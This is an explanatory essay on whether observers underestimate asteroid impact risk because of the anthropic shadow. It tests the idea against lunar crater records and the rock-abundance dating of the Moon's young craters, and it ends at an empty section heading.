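# Using the Moon's Craters to Test Whether Survivors Underestimate Impact Risk

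## The claim to be tested: that survivors underestimate impact rates

The anthropic shadow is the set of past disasters that people could not find in their own planet's record, because those disasters would have prevented the people from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that anyone who estimates the risk of rare natural catastrophes from Earth's history will underestimate it, because only a planet that escaped the worst ones has anyone on it to read the record. Their argument covers supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars, and impacts by asteroids and comets. The Moon may provide a check for impacts, because the same population of objects strikes it and its craters remain whether or not anything on Earth survives.

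### Reading impact rates from craters

The impact flux is the number of asteroids and comets above a given size that strike a body per unit of time. Geologists can estimate it by counting the craters above some diameter on a surface of known age, then dividing by the surface's area and age. *A new chronology for the Moon and Mercury* (2009) does this for Earth using craters wider than 20 km on the North American and Eurasian cratons, the old and stable cores of those continents. It assumes that the craters accumulated over 375 million years (Myr).

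A crater is far wider than the object that makes it. *Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering* (Bailer-Jones, 2011) reports that the object that made the 1.2 km Barringer crater in Arizona was probably only 50 m across. An object 10 to 20 km across made the 180 km Chicxulub crater in Mexico at the end of the age of dinosaurs. Small craters far outnumber large ones, and the size-frequency distribution describes how steeply the number falls as size rises. *The inner solar system cratering record and the evolution of impactor populations* (Strom, Malhotra and colleagues, 2014) reports that craters from roughly the last 3.7 billion years follow a simple power law up to about 100 km. This law implies that the number of craters larger than a given diameter falls to about a quarter when that diameter doubles.

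Earth is a poor place to count craters. Strom and colleagues note that seafloor spreading has destroyed about 60% of the planet's surface in the past 200 Myr, and that the oceans screen out smaller objects. On land, erosion, sediment and the movement of the crust erase or bury craters. *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* (Schmieder and Kring, 2020) lists only 200 proven impact structures. Its photographs show how small craters degrade. Barringer, about 60,000 years old, still has its rim and a hummocky blanket of debris. At Tswaing in South Africa, which is about 220,000 years old, erosion has smoothed these features. Brent in Canada is about 453 Myr old and so full of sediment that geologists know it mostly from drilling.

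This loss is called preservation bias, and it is large. *Giant comets and mass extinctions of life* (2015) estimates that, for the past 500 Myr, the catalogue is only about 15% complete for craters wider than 20 km and about 5% complete for those wider than 10 km. Bailer-Jones also found the bias in crater ages. Among craters larger than 5 km, the recorded rate declines steadily going back over 250 Myr, as expected if impacts occurred at a constant rate and craters were slowly erased.

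Preservation bias is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when a method of collecting data reaches only part of what is being studied. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, gives the example of a fishing net with a mesh too wide to catch small fish. Someone who judged the lake by the catch would conclude that it held no small fish. An observation selection effect works the same way, except that the data are limited to places where an observer exists to see them.

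### The single-event model

The 2010 paper formalizes the argument with a toy model that Ćirković had already set out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The model covers one kind of catastrophe over one period of the past. B₂ means that the catastrophe occurred, B₁ that it did not, and E that we exist today. P is the physical probability of B₂, before conditioning on E. Q, the survival probability, is the chance that the line leading to human observers survives one such catastrophe.

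If the catastrophe did not happen, the model treats our existence as certain, so P(E | B₁) = 1. If it did happen, P(E | B₂) = Q. Bayes's formula, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, weighs the two histories that could have led to us. A history with the catastrophe and with us in it has probability P × Q, and a history without the catastrophe has probability (1 − P) × 1. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is PQ as a share of the total:

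$$P(B_2 \mid E) = \frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

The result is never larger than P, and it is smaller whenever the event is uncertain and some chance of extinction comes with it. The overconfidence parameter, η, measures the gap as the true probability divided by the probability given that we exist:

$$\eta = \frac{P}{P(B_2 \mid E)} = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}.$$

The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago and, on one speculative hypothesis, cut humanity to about 1,000 people. Suppose such an eruption has an even chance of occurring in a million years (P = 0.5) and our lineage survives it one time in ten (Q = 0.1). Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption, and all of these go on to have observers. The other 500 have the eruption, and only 50 of them go on to have observers. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which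 50, or one in eleven, have the eruption in their past. The true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high, so η = 5.5.

The distortion is greater for rarer events. The formula for η can also be written as 1/Q − P(1 − Q)/Q. As P shrinks, the second term approaches zero and η approaches 1/Q, so with Q = 0.1 the understatement approaches tenfold. If the event is certain to happen (P = 1), η = 1, because every surviving planet's record includes it.

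As Q goes to 0, η grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly have wiped us out. Tegmark and Bostrom had made the same point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, arguing that we should expect to find ourselves on a planet that has not yet been destroyed, however frequent such catastrophes are.

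The algebra is correct. The claim also depends on treating P(B₂ | E) as the estimate survivors will reach from their own record. This holds on average across the 1,000 planets, since 50 of the surviving records show one eruption and 500 show none. But Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that people on a single planet should therefore correct their estimate. The 2010 paper also sketches a version of the model for a series of disasters.

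The model also assumes that a catastrophe can only make observers less likely to evolve. Ćirković pointed out in 2007 that a smaller impact at the end of the Cretaceous might have prevented humans as surely as a larger one, because mass extinctions open room for new kinds of animal. Any observers will find enough upheaval in their past to have driven their own evolution, even if catastrophes are typically rarer than their record suggests. Survivors might therefore overestimate the rate of medium-sized impacts. Nobody knows how to quantify this effect, but because of it, the direction of the bias is clear only for the most destructive events.

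### The empty corner of the crater plot

The 2010 paper shows where the missing disasters should lie on a diagram of severity (vertical axis) against time from Earth's formation to the present (horizontal axis). Events above a boundary on the diagram are incompatible with our existence now, so they lie in the shadow. The boundary slopes down towards the present because life takes tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. A catastrophe in the distant past leaves time for observers to evolve afterwards, while the same catastrophe a million years ago does not. The Chicxulub impact left enough time for humans to evolve, but there would probably have been no observers 2 Myr after it. The paper suggests that if an object 100 km across had struck at any time in the past 545 Myr or so, nobody would be here to find the crater.

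Preservation bias removes small and old craters from the record through erosion, whereas the shadow hides large, recent ones. As a possible illustration of the shadow, Ćirković and colleagues plotted the diameters of known craters against their ages, using the Earth Impact Database, a catalogue at the University of New Brunswick. The corner for large, recent craters is empty, with Chicxulub the one clear outlier.

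Readers of LessWrong, an online discussion forum, criticized the plot in a 2013 thread called *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*. One complaint was that the contrast rests on just two events in the opposite corner, presumably Vredefort in South Africa (250 km wide and about 2,020 Myr old) and Sudbury in Canada (200 km, 1,850 Myr). A commenter redrew the plot from the database, which took three attempts, partly because an age range of 1,700 to 2,100 Myr had become the number 17,002,100. Over the full record, the new plots showed less sign of a shadow than the original. They showed a mild hint of one in the period since Chicxulub, mostly from the three biggest craters, and none in the last 3 Myr. The commenter remained open to the idea but saw only a faint sign of it in the craters.

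One of the earlier attempts had plotted the craters on logarithmic axes, where their sizes appear to slope down towards the present. Another commenter explained why random data would do the same. Suppose that a big crater forms every 2 Myr on average. A logarithmic time axis gives the span from 1 to 10 Myr ago the same width as the span from 100 to 1,000 Myr ago, but the first contains four or five big craters and the second about 450. The last 1 Myr will usually contain none. Larger craters are rarer, so the gap between the most recent one and the present is usually longer, which makes the sizes appear to slope down.

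Schmieder and Kring's list shows the same staircase. The table gives the youngest well-dated structure at or above each size. It omits Karakul, a 52-km-wide structure in Tajikistan, because its age is known only to be at most 60 Myr.

| Diameter at least | Youngest structure | Age (Myr) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | Pantasma, Nicaragua (14 km) | 0.8 |
| 20 km | Ries, Germany (24 km) | 14.8 |
| 40 km | Chesapeake Bay, United States (40–45 km) | 34.9 |
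| 100 km | Popigai, Russia (100 km) | 36.6 |
| 150 km | Chicxulub, Mexico (180 km) | 66.1 |
| 200 km | Sudbury, Canada (200 km) | 1,850 |

The 2010 plot had a linear time axis, so the point about logarithms does not apply to it. Its problem is that it includes few large craters. The list has three structures of 100 km or more from the past 250 Myr (Manicouagan in Canada, Chicxulub and Popigai), or about one every 80 Myr. If such craters form at random at that steady rate, the chance of finding none in the latest 30 Myr is about 70%. The corner of the plot for large, recent craters would therefore most likely be empty even without a shadow, so the plot is hardly evidence for one. The calculation does not rule out a shadow, though, because its rate comes from the same record that a shadow would have biased.

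A more formal analysis supports the same conclusion. Bailer-Jones took 18 craters wider than 35 km and younger than 400 Myr from the same database and compared several models of how the impact rate might have varied. A constant rate explained them best. If the shadow extended to craters of this size, they should become rarer towards the present. But Bailer-Jones notes that there is little evidence linking any mass extinction except the one at Chicxulub to a giant impact. Most of the 18 impacts were therefore probably survivable, and their steady rate is little evidence about the rate of unsurvivable ones.

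### Why the 2010 paper set the Moon aside

Ćirković and colleagues accept that evidence from outside Earth can escape the bias. They write that Earth's history alone could not reveal the chance that a black hole will destroy the planet tomorrow, but a census of nearby stars and other objects can, because it does not depend on Earth's having survived. They also consider the Moon, and grant that its impact history is in theory easier to obtain than Earth's because erosion there is orders of magnitude weaker.

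In practice they set it aside for two reasons. First, nobody in 2010 could precisely date a large set of lunar craters, though methods have since improved. Second, most of the large lunar craters come from the Late Heavy Bombardment, about 4.0 to 3.8 billion years ago, when impacts were far more frequent, so a plot of them all would badly misrepresent normal times. In Strom and colleagues' figures, the ancient population of craters wider than 10 km is more than ten times as dense as the younger one, which supports the second reason. But the figures also weaken it, because the craters on the lunar maria, dark lava plains that formed later, separately record more recent impacts.

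The 2010 paper also describes a test that avoids the dating problem because it needs no crater ages. The test would extrapolate from Earth's smaller craters, which the shadow should not affect, to larger sizes, and compare the result with the size-frequency distribution on other bodies. The paper gives two reasons to doubt this method. Nobody knows at what size the extrapolation should begin, and a size-frequency distribution is an average over time, so it could hide changes in the population of impactors.

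The same paper acknowledges in a footnote that direct searches for near-Earth objects already mattered more than counting and dating craters for estimating the present and future impact hazard. It leaves open only a faint possibility that telescopes had missed a population of large, dark objects that could be detected only by the traces it had left.

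## What the Moon's record can and cannot reveal

The Moon's craters can help avoid the anthropic shadow because the same population of asteroids and comets struck the Moon, and no impact there could have prevented people from existing to count the craters. An early form of this argument appeared in the 2013 LessWrong thread about the 2010 paper. One commenter recommended estimating impact risk from other bodies in the solar system because their records are nearly free of anthropic bias and are easier to read, since most of these bodies lack plate tectonics. Another replied that researchers had already done this and found no sign of a heavy bias, but gave no citation, only an impression that nobody had ever thought Earth had too few impacts.

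The Planetary Society's *#LPSC2018* (2018), a report from a planetary science conference, puts Earth's total at barely 180 craters, far fewer than the Moon has, and raises the possibility that Earth was lucky. Preservation bias accounts for at least part of the difference, so the raw counts alone can't show whether it was. A proper test has to work out how our survival affects each body's record, and how many hits Earth should have for each one on the Moon.

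### What survival does to each record

Suppose that dangerous objects strike Earth at random, m times on average over some period. The number of hits then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for rare random events, and the chance of exactly k hits is $e^{-m}m^k/k!$. If our lineage survives each hit with probability Q, it survives all k of them with probability $Q^k$. Multiplying the two gives

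$$P(k \text{ hits and survival}) = e^{-m(1-Q)} \times \frac{e^{-Qm}(Qm)^k}{k!}.$$

The factor before the multiplication sign is the chance of surviving the whole period. The rest is another Poisson distribution, with mean Qm. At a fixed flux, survivors therefore find on average only a fraction Q of the hits that planets like theirs receive. If m = 100 and Q = 0.1, planets take an average of 100 hits, but those with survivors have taken an average of 10.

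Our survival does not bias the Moon's crater count. Our ancestors' survival depended on what struck Earth, and for a given impact flux, hits on the Moon are statistically independent of hits on Earth. At that flux, the lunar count therefore has the same distribution whether or not anyone on Earth survives.

Survival and lunar cratering are independent only for a given impact flux. Across planets with different fluxes, the two are related, because where the flux is low, observers survive more often and moons have fewer craters. This relation is due entirely to the flux, which is what the lunar craters are meant to measure.

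The argument would also weaken if Earth shielded the Moon or deflected many objects into it. In simulations, *Current bombardment of the Earth-Moon system* (2006) found almost no difference in cratering between the Moon's near and far sides, so Earth appears to have little effect.

### Twenty hits on Earth for each one on the Moon

Earth's radius is 6,371 km and the Moon's is 1,737 km, so Earth presents about 13.4 times the target area. Its gravity also pulls in objects that would otherwise have passed by. This gravitational focusing multiplies a body's effective area by $1 + (v_e/v)^2$, where $v_e$ is the speed needed to escape from its surface and v is the object's speed before the body's gravity accelerates it. The escape speeds are 11.2 km/s for Earth and 2.4 km/s for the Moon, so the Earth–Moon impact ratio is

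$$r = \left(\frac{6371}{1737}\right)^2 \times \frac{1 + (11.2/v)^2}{1 + (2.4/v)^2}.$$

At 17 km/s this gives 13.4 × 1.43 / 1.02, or about 19. Gravity pulls in slower objects more easily, so r is about 29 at 10 km/s and 15 at 30 km/s. *Current bombardment of the Earth-Moon system* found an average lunar impact speed of 20 km/s, at which r is between 17 and 18. Slow objects raise the average ratio more than fast ones lower it, so 20 is a reasonable round figure. An error of a few units is small compared with the suspected tenfold bias.

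The ratio applies to impacting objects, not craters. The same asteroid would make craters of different sizes on Earth and the Moon because gravity and impact speed differ, so comparing the two records requires first estimating impactor sizes from crater sizes.

### What a shadow would look like

If survivors see only a fraction Q of Earth's hits but all of the Moon's, they should find fewer craters on Earth than the Moon's record predicts. With Q = 0.1, the expected ratio of Earth hits to Moon hits in their records drops from 20 to 2.

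Suppose Earth has ten craters from potentially lethal impacts, and erosion has erased none. Taken at face value, these craters imply ten hits on Earth and 0.5 on the Moon. Someone who corrects for a shadow with Q = 0.1 would infer 100 hits on Earth and therefore 5 on the Moon. The table compares the two predictions.

| Lunar craters found | Chance at the uncorrected rate | Chance at the "corrected" rate | What the count favours |
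|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.7% | uncorrected, 90 to 1 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.4% | uncorrected, 9 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.6% | 8.4% | neither |
| 3 | 1.3% | 14% | corrected, 11 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.016% | 18% | corrected, 1,100 to 1 |

Even a few lunar craters can therefore be strong evidence about whether Earth's record understates impact risk. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that this anthropic shadow exists and estimates that it shortens Earth's future habitability by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. If impact rates were understated by the same factor, we would expect 5 to 50 craters on the Moon for every ten on Earth, rather than about 0.5.

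The test has less statistical power for the largest impacts, which are the most likely to produce an anthropic shadow. Earth's three known structures of 100 km or more from the past 250 Myr imply about 0.15 such impacts on the Moon in the same period, or 1.5 if a shadow with Q = 0.1 has made the rate inferred from Earth ten times too low. Finding none on the Moon would favour the lower rate by only about 4 to 1.

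Erosion can also look like a shadow. If Earth's catalogue is only 15% complete for craters wider than 20 km, that loss alone would make Earth look like a planet with Q = 0.15. A shortage that shrinks as crater size rises suggests geology, but there would be reason to suspect a shadow if it grew instead. Anyone who needs only Earth's impact rate can multiply the lunar rate by 20 and ignore Earth's craters.

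### Thomas's argument that there is nothing to correct

Thomas argues that people on Earth had no bias to remove, with or without a Moon. In an example called Supervolcano, one person lives in each generation until extinction. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, the latest in a long line, knows Q and finds that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that P is close to f, just as if he had tossed a coin many times and counted the heads.

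Two effects cancel in Jack's case. His line's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that survival, the frequency he observes is evidence that the true rate is higher. The numbers from the 2010 paper's example illustrate this. Suppose the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 on 100,000 planets and 1/11 on another 100,000, Q = 0.1, and eleven periods pass.

| | Chance 1/2 per period | Chance 1/11 per period |
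|---|---|---|
| Planets with survivors | 139 | 39,103 |
| Planets with survivors and exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Among survivors, a record of one eruption is about four times as common on the dangerous planets (54 of 139) as on the safe ones (3,855 of 39,103). This is the effect the 2010 paper describes. But the safe planets have 281 times as many survivors, so someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods is 72 times as likely to be on a safe planet as on a dangerous one. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone.

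The cancellation is exact because, once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, P does not affect the probability that any of them was fatal. Thomas illustrates this with a man who tosses a coin to measure its bias while his dog watches. Each time the coin lands heads, the dog has a known chance of barking. The dog never barks, but the man has already counted the heads, so the silence gives him no new information about the coin.

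On this account, the overconfidence parameter of 5.5 is based on what Jack should expect if he already knew that P was 1/2, which is eruptions in about one period in eleven. It does not follow that he should infer a P of 1/2 if he finds eruptions in one period in eleven. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect, the same error as taking a negative medical test as proof of health when the disease was almost certain beforehand.

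Thomas also answers Bostrom's analogy of a wide-meshed fishing net. A net's mesh size normally doesn't depend on which fish are in the water. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its wide mesh would be evidence that the pond held no small fish. Thomas compares Jack's existence to the designed net, because a long line of generations is more likely where fatal eruptions are rare.

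In a variant of the case, Jill studies Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, she could have found an Earth with no survivors. But both know the same history and the same survival probability, and differ only in that one knows "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect their estimates of the eruption rate, so the estimates should be the same.

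Like Jill, someone who studies the Moon's craters has evidence that Earth's fate could not have hidden from them. But Jill studies Earth's own record, whereas lunar craters are a separate sample of the same flux. If Thomas is right, that sample adds data but does not correct a bias. Finding more lunar craters than Earth's record predicts would not refute Thomas, because a reasonable estimate from a lucky record can still be wrong.

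### The 2010 paper's model of many events

The 2010 paper contains a formula that supports Thomas, though Ćirković and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Their model has N occasions on which a disaster could occur. Let α be the chance of a disaster on each occasion, β the chance that a disaster is lethal (so β = 1 − Q), k the number of disasters in the record, and O the fact that an observer exists. Then

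$$P(k, O \mid \alpha, \beta) = \left[\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\right] \times \left[(1-\beta)^k\right].$$

α appears only in the left-hand bracket, which is the formula for k heads in N tosses of a biased coin, and β appears only in the right-hand bracket. Ćirković and colleagues start by treating all values of α and β as equally likely, so their estimate of α depends on the coin formula alone. The resulting distribution for α peaks at k/N and has a mean of (k + 1)/(N + 2), exactly as it would for disasters that never kill.

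In the paper's example, with two disasters on four occasions, the peak and the average of the estimated probability of disaster are both 1/2. Survival affects only the estimate of lethality, β. Its average value falls from 1/2 to 1/4 because people who have survived two disasters have some reason to think such disasters survivable.

Dividing the formula by $(1-\alpha\beta)^N$, the probability that an observer exists, treats existence as given and brings back the shadow. With β fixed at 0.9, this raises the value of α that best fits two disasters in four from 0.5 to 0.91. The single-event model includes this division for a fixed P.

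Ćirković and colleagues planned to simulate many worlds for each pair of values and expected to find strong bias among the survivors, as such a simulation would. But examining each pair separately leaves out how few survivors the dangerous settings produce, which is the evidence Thomas says people should use.

### How defenders of the shadow can answer

Defenders can say the division is right because nobody could have observed their own non-existence. This defence depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Under the self-indication assumption, one's existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, so survival counts fully against a high rate and the shadow disappears. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from the observers in their world, without favouring worlds that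 have more observers.

Thomas relies on neither, but on the principle that people in normal situations should match their confidence to the chances they know, whatever the right view may be for someone with no idea who or where they are. Thomas expects this principle to be controversial.

The choice between these assumptions may matter less than it seems. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called trammell considered a world that lasts at most two years, with an annual extinction risk equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. For someone alive in the second year, both assumptions lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. The probability would stay at 50% only if one first picked a moment in history and then picked among the worlds that still had observers then. The commenter doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

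Another participant, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet to the example. The two assumptions then give slightly different results, 38.5% for self-sampling and 35.7% for self-indication. Finnveden thought the gap could become large only if people compared themselves solely with observers at the same stage of their own planets' histories.

The best case for the shadow combines that narrow comparison with a universe of very many planets. Some planets then have survivors whatever the impact rate, so the existence of survivors is no evidence about the rate. But this argument requires the planets to share one unknown rate. As Finnveden noted, the disagreement disappears if the universe contains both dangerous and safe planets, because most survivors are then on the safe ones.

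Impact rates probably do vary in this way. Ćirković cited observations of Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star whose debris disc may hold about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as the solar system's. Any Earth-like planet there would probably be hit much more often than Earth. The shadow is therefore harder to defend for impacts than for a catastrophe whose rate is the same everywhere, for example because the laws of physics set it.

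Will Howard tried to defend the anthropic shadow with a decision problem. A player survives a series of draws from a jar in which a red ball means extinction, and must then choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk. Howard argued that ordinary updating would mislead this player, who can only have seen safe draws. He withdrew the argument after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, because more players survive when red balls are rare.

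Finding no craters on the Moon would not be enough to persuade someone who still treats survival as given. For that person, the ten Earth craters in the earlier example favour 100 hits over 10 by about 1.2 million to one, and the absence of lunar craters reduces that ratio only by a factor of 90. The best estimate falls from 100 hits to about 67. A larger lunar sample could close the rest of the gap.

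### A lucky Earth and a quiet period

So far we have assumed that the flux was constant and that luck affected only where the objects landed. If many dangerous objects crossed Earth's path and happened to miss, the Moon would still have received its share, and its craters would show that Earth had been lucky. But the flux itself may have been low for a time. Both bodies would then have few craters from that period, still in a ratio of about 20 to 1, and comparing them would reveal nothing unusual.

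Survivors are also more likely to have had a quiet history. Suppose that Earth was equally likely to have had an average of 2 dangerous impacts or 10, with a 10% chance of surviving each one (Q = 0.1). The chance of surviving the whole history is about 17% in the quiet case and 0.01% in the busy one, so survivors are some 1,300 times as likely to have had the quiet one. Their Moon would correctly record the low flux, and they would underestimate future risk only if they assumed that the flux would stay low.

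A single count of lunar craters cannot show whether survivors underestimate impact risk, because it averages quiet and busy periods together. Ćirković and colleagues raised the same objection to using size-frequency distributions. A long record of dated craters can help, because our existence constrains the impact rate of a billion years ago less than that of the past 100 million years. If survivors owed their existence to a recent lull, they might find a lower impact rate in recent times than in earlier ones, excluding the heavy bombardment of the early solar system. Mazrouei (2019) reported the opposite, a 2.6-fold rise about 290 million years ago.

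The Moon also cannot show whether the whole solar system has always been unusually calm. If it has, people who took it as typical would underestimate the danger on planets around other stars, which was Ćirković's main concern in 2007, but they would not be wrong about the danger to Earth.

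## Dating the Moon's young craters

Researchers need dated craters to look for a recent lull in impacts, but they have dated only a handful of the Moon's craters from returned rock samples. For most of the others, they have to estimate ages from orbit. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues did this for 111 craters in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic* (2019) by measuring how rocky the ground around each one still is.

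### Rocks that stay warm at night

A large impact digs into bedrock and scatters boulders around the crater. Boulders hold heat better than the fine lunar soil, or regolith, so they stay warm during the lunar night after the soil has cooled. Members of the team compared this in The Next Web (2019) to a beach after sunset, where sand cools quickly and large rocks stay warm.

Diviner, an instrument on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, measures the Moon's heat in several infrared channels. Ground that mixes warm rock with cold soil has a different apparent temperature in each channel, and researchers can use the differences to work out what share of the ground is rock, called the rock abundance. Around a crater, rock abundance falls with age as tiny impacts and daily heating and cooling break down the boulders. After about a billion years, the ground there is no rockier than the rest of the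 surface.

Ghent and colleagues first calibrated this decline in 2014, using nine craters whose ages researchers had estimated by other means. Mazrouei and colleagues updated the calibration. For each crater they used the abundance that separates the rockiest 5% of the surrounding ground from the rest. They excluded the crater's interior, where material sliding downhill exposes new boulders, as well as steep slopes and large deposits of impact melt. The best fit was

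$$\text{rock abundance} = 0.33 \times (\text{age in Myr})^{-0.5}.$$

A crater's age in millions of years is (0.33 / rock abundance)², where rock abundance is the fraction of the ground covered by rocks. An abundance of 0.033 gives 10², or 100 million years, and half that abundance gives 400 million years. Because the ratio is squared, a 10% error in abundance causes an error of about 20% in age.

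The curve is also uncertain. The published errors on the nine calibrating ages reflected only the number of small craters counted, so the team added a further error, which they estimated at about 30% of each age. If the 0.33 is wrong, every age changes by the same factor, which shifts the date of any change in the impact rate but not its size. A wrong exponent is more serious because it stretches or shrinks old ages relative to young ones, which can create a false change in the rate or hide a real one.

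### A rise in the impact rate

The 111 craters are at least 10 km wide, large enough to have reached the bedrock beneath the regolith. Two of them have estimated ages above 1,000 Myr. The others fall into these age groups:

| Estimated age (Myr) | Lunar craters |
|---|---|
| 0–200 | 44 |
| 200–400 | 25 |
| 400–600 | 22 |
| 600–800 | 11 |
| 800–1,000 | 7 |

Of the dated craters, 56 formed in the last 290 Myr and 53 in the 710 Myr before that, so the recent rate is about 2.6 times as high. This ratio is calculated as if the ages were exact. To account for their uncertainty, Mazrouei and colleagues simulated 20 million impact histories, some with a constant rate and some with a single jump, and varied the calibration curve each time. They kept the 0.01% that best matched the observed ages.

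For the Moon alone, this gave a rise by a factor of 2.1 (95% range 1.4 to 20.6) at some time between 220 and 770 Ma. The odds in favour of a jump over a constant rate were about 11 to 1. The team then fitted the lunar craters jointly with 38 terrestrial craters at least 20 km wide and less than 650 Myr old. The estimated rise became a factor of 2.6 (range 1.7 to 4.7), with a most probable date of 290 Ma, and the odds in favour of a jump increased to 160 to 1.

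The joint result is more precise, but it can't be used to check Earth's record independently because it uses data from Earth's craters. Only the fit to the Moon's craters alone can be used that way, and it allows anything from a 40% rise to a twentyfold one.

### The assumption of steady small impacts

The nine calibrating ages come from counts of small craters that later formed on the debris around the large ones. The rock-abundance ages therefore depend on crater counts too, as Lagain, Kreslavsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*. Converting such counts into ages requires knowing the rate of small impacts, which researchers usually assume has been constant.

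The main evidence for a constant rate comes from three places dated using lunar samples: the Apollo 12 landing site (about 3.2 Ga), Copernicus crater (0.8 Ga) and Tycho crater (0.1 Ga). The density of small craters at these sites fits a roughly steady rate. But the sample ages have weaknesses. Tycho's age comes from a landslide that debris from the Tycho impact may have triggered, and it depends on how long cosmic rays have been striking the rocks there. *Noble gas exposure ages of samples from Cone and North Ray craters* (2021) found that such exposure ages can vary considerably for a single sample, because published estimates of how fast cosmic rays produce the measured gases differ.

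Large impacts could plausibly have become more common while small ones did not. Most objects that hit Earth and the Moon come from the asteroid belt, where the breakup of a large asteroid creates fragments of many sizes. Collisions grind down the metre-sized fragments within a few million to tens of millions of years, but larger ones may keep reaching the inner solar system for hundreds of millions of years.

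Mazrouei and colleagues acknowledged that a constant rate of large impacts and a fall in the rate of small ones about 290 million years ago could also explain the lunar ages. They rejected this explanation partly because the lunar ages would then no longer match those of Earth's craters, so this defence of the lunar result also relies on Earth's record.

They also recalibrated the curve using only the sample ages of Copernicus and Tycho, which avoids the assumption about small impacts. The data still favoured a jump, by about 7 to 1, but its median date moved to about 630 Ma. This result supports a change in the impact rate at some point, but gives little support for a date of 290 Ma.

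### How much erosion has Earth had?

Among Earth's craters wider than 20 km and younger than 650 Myr, older ones are scarce. Mazrouei and colleagues argue that this is mostly because the impact rate was lower in the past, rather than because of preservation bias.

Kimberlites, rocks formed in explosive eruptions that begin deep in the mantle, provide independent evidence of how much the land has eroded. These eruptions leave carrot-shaped pipes 1 to 2 km deep, often in the same stable parts of the continents as large craters. More than 2 km of erosion would have removed most of the pipes. But pipes from the past 541 Myr are fairly common, which suggests that most of these areas have lost less than 1 km of rock since 650 Ma. A crater 20 km wide is initially about 2 km deep, so it should have survived.

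Few craters or kimberlite pipes on Earth are older than about 650 million years. That age coincides with the "Snowball Earth" glaciations, when ice may have stripped kilometres of rock from the continents.

Erosion should also remove smaller craters first, but above 20 km the size-frequency distributions of craters on Earth and the Moon are very similar. This similarity is also some evidence against an anthropic shadow that hides more of the larger craters. However, the lunar list has only 23 craters of at least 20 km, too few to reveal a gap among the very largest.

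Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on "Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic"*, replied that erosion can explain Earth's record. According to Lagain and colleagues, Hergarten's team reproduced the ages of Earth's craters with a constant impact rate and erosion that was steady over time but varied from place to place. For example, if craters lasted 300 Myr on half of the land and indefinitely on the other half, a constant impact rate would leave twice as many craters per million years from the past 300 Myr as from earlier times.

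Two of the critics had earlier used craters to measure erosion. Hergarten and Kenkmann (2018), in *Interactive comment on "Has erosion globally increased?"*, explain that a crater's rim may wear away quickly, but the crater remains detectable until erosion reaches the base of the altered rock under its floor. Their method assumes an impact rate to infer erosion from the surviving craters, so it can't independently show that the rate was constant. Erosion estimates from kimberlites don't depend on an assumed impact rate, but they cover only some places, and erosion was sometimes severe even there. Parts of southern Africa lost more than 1 to 1.5 km of rock in the Late Cretaceous.

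Mazrouei and colleagues published a response to the critics in 2019. *An 800-Million-Year-Old Impact Shower on the Terrestrial Planets* (Bottke, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2026) cites it to support the view that the shortage of craters between 290 and 650 Ma reflects fewer impacts. Bottke also co-wrote the 2019 study, so this restates the team's position rather than adding outside support.

### The shape of the calibration curve

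Hergarten and colleagues also argued that the lunar rise may be an artefact of the calibration. Lagain and colleagues report that the rise disappeared when the critics replaced the power law with an exponential curve, which fitted the nine craters about equally well.

Under the power law, rock abundance halves between 100 and 400 Myr of age, then takes another 1,200 Myr to halve again. Under a pure exponential, every halving takes the same time. The 2019 list has 47 craters with power-law ages between 100 and 400 Myr, and 42 with ages between 400 and 1,600 Myr. If the decline were exponential, these two spans would be equally long, and the impact rate would have been nearly constant across them.

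A pure exponential can't be a full explanation, though. The preceding halving, from 25 to 100 Myr on the power law, contains only 19 craters, so the same reasoning would imply a recent fall instead of a rise. Still, the example shows that the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The published range of 1.4 to 20.6 doesn't include this uncertainty, because every simulation used a power law.

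Lagain and colleagues also looked for a rise on Mars, which should have experienced any long surge of asteroids too. They used a neural network to find small craters on the debris around 521 craters wider than 20 km, and estimated the large craters' ages from the counts. They judged the record complete for the last 600 Myr, when 49 of these large craters formed. Craters formed 1.9 times as often in the second half of this period as in the first, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the impact rate had most likely been constant, and that the lunar rise was probably due to dating errors.

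The Martian result is weaker evidence for a constant rate than it seems. Of the 49 craters, 32 are younger than 300 Myr. There would be about 25 if the rate had been constant, and about 35 if it had risen 2.6-fold at 290 Ma. The sample is therefore too small to rule out the rise that Mazrouei and colleagues reported, and if anything it fits that rise slightly better than a constant rate. Lagain and colleagues also acknowledge that crater counts can't reveal a change that affected small and large impacts equally.

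### A shower about 800 million years ago

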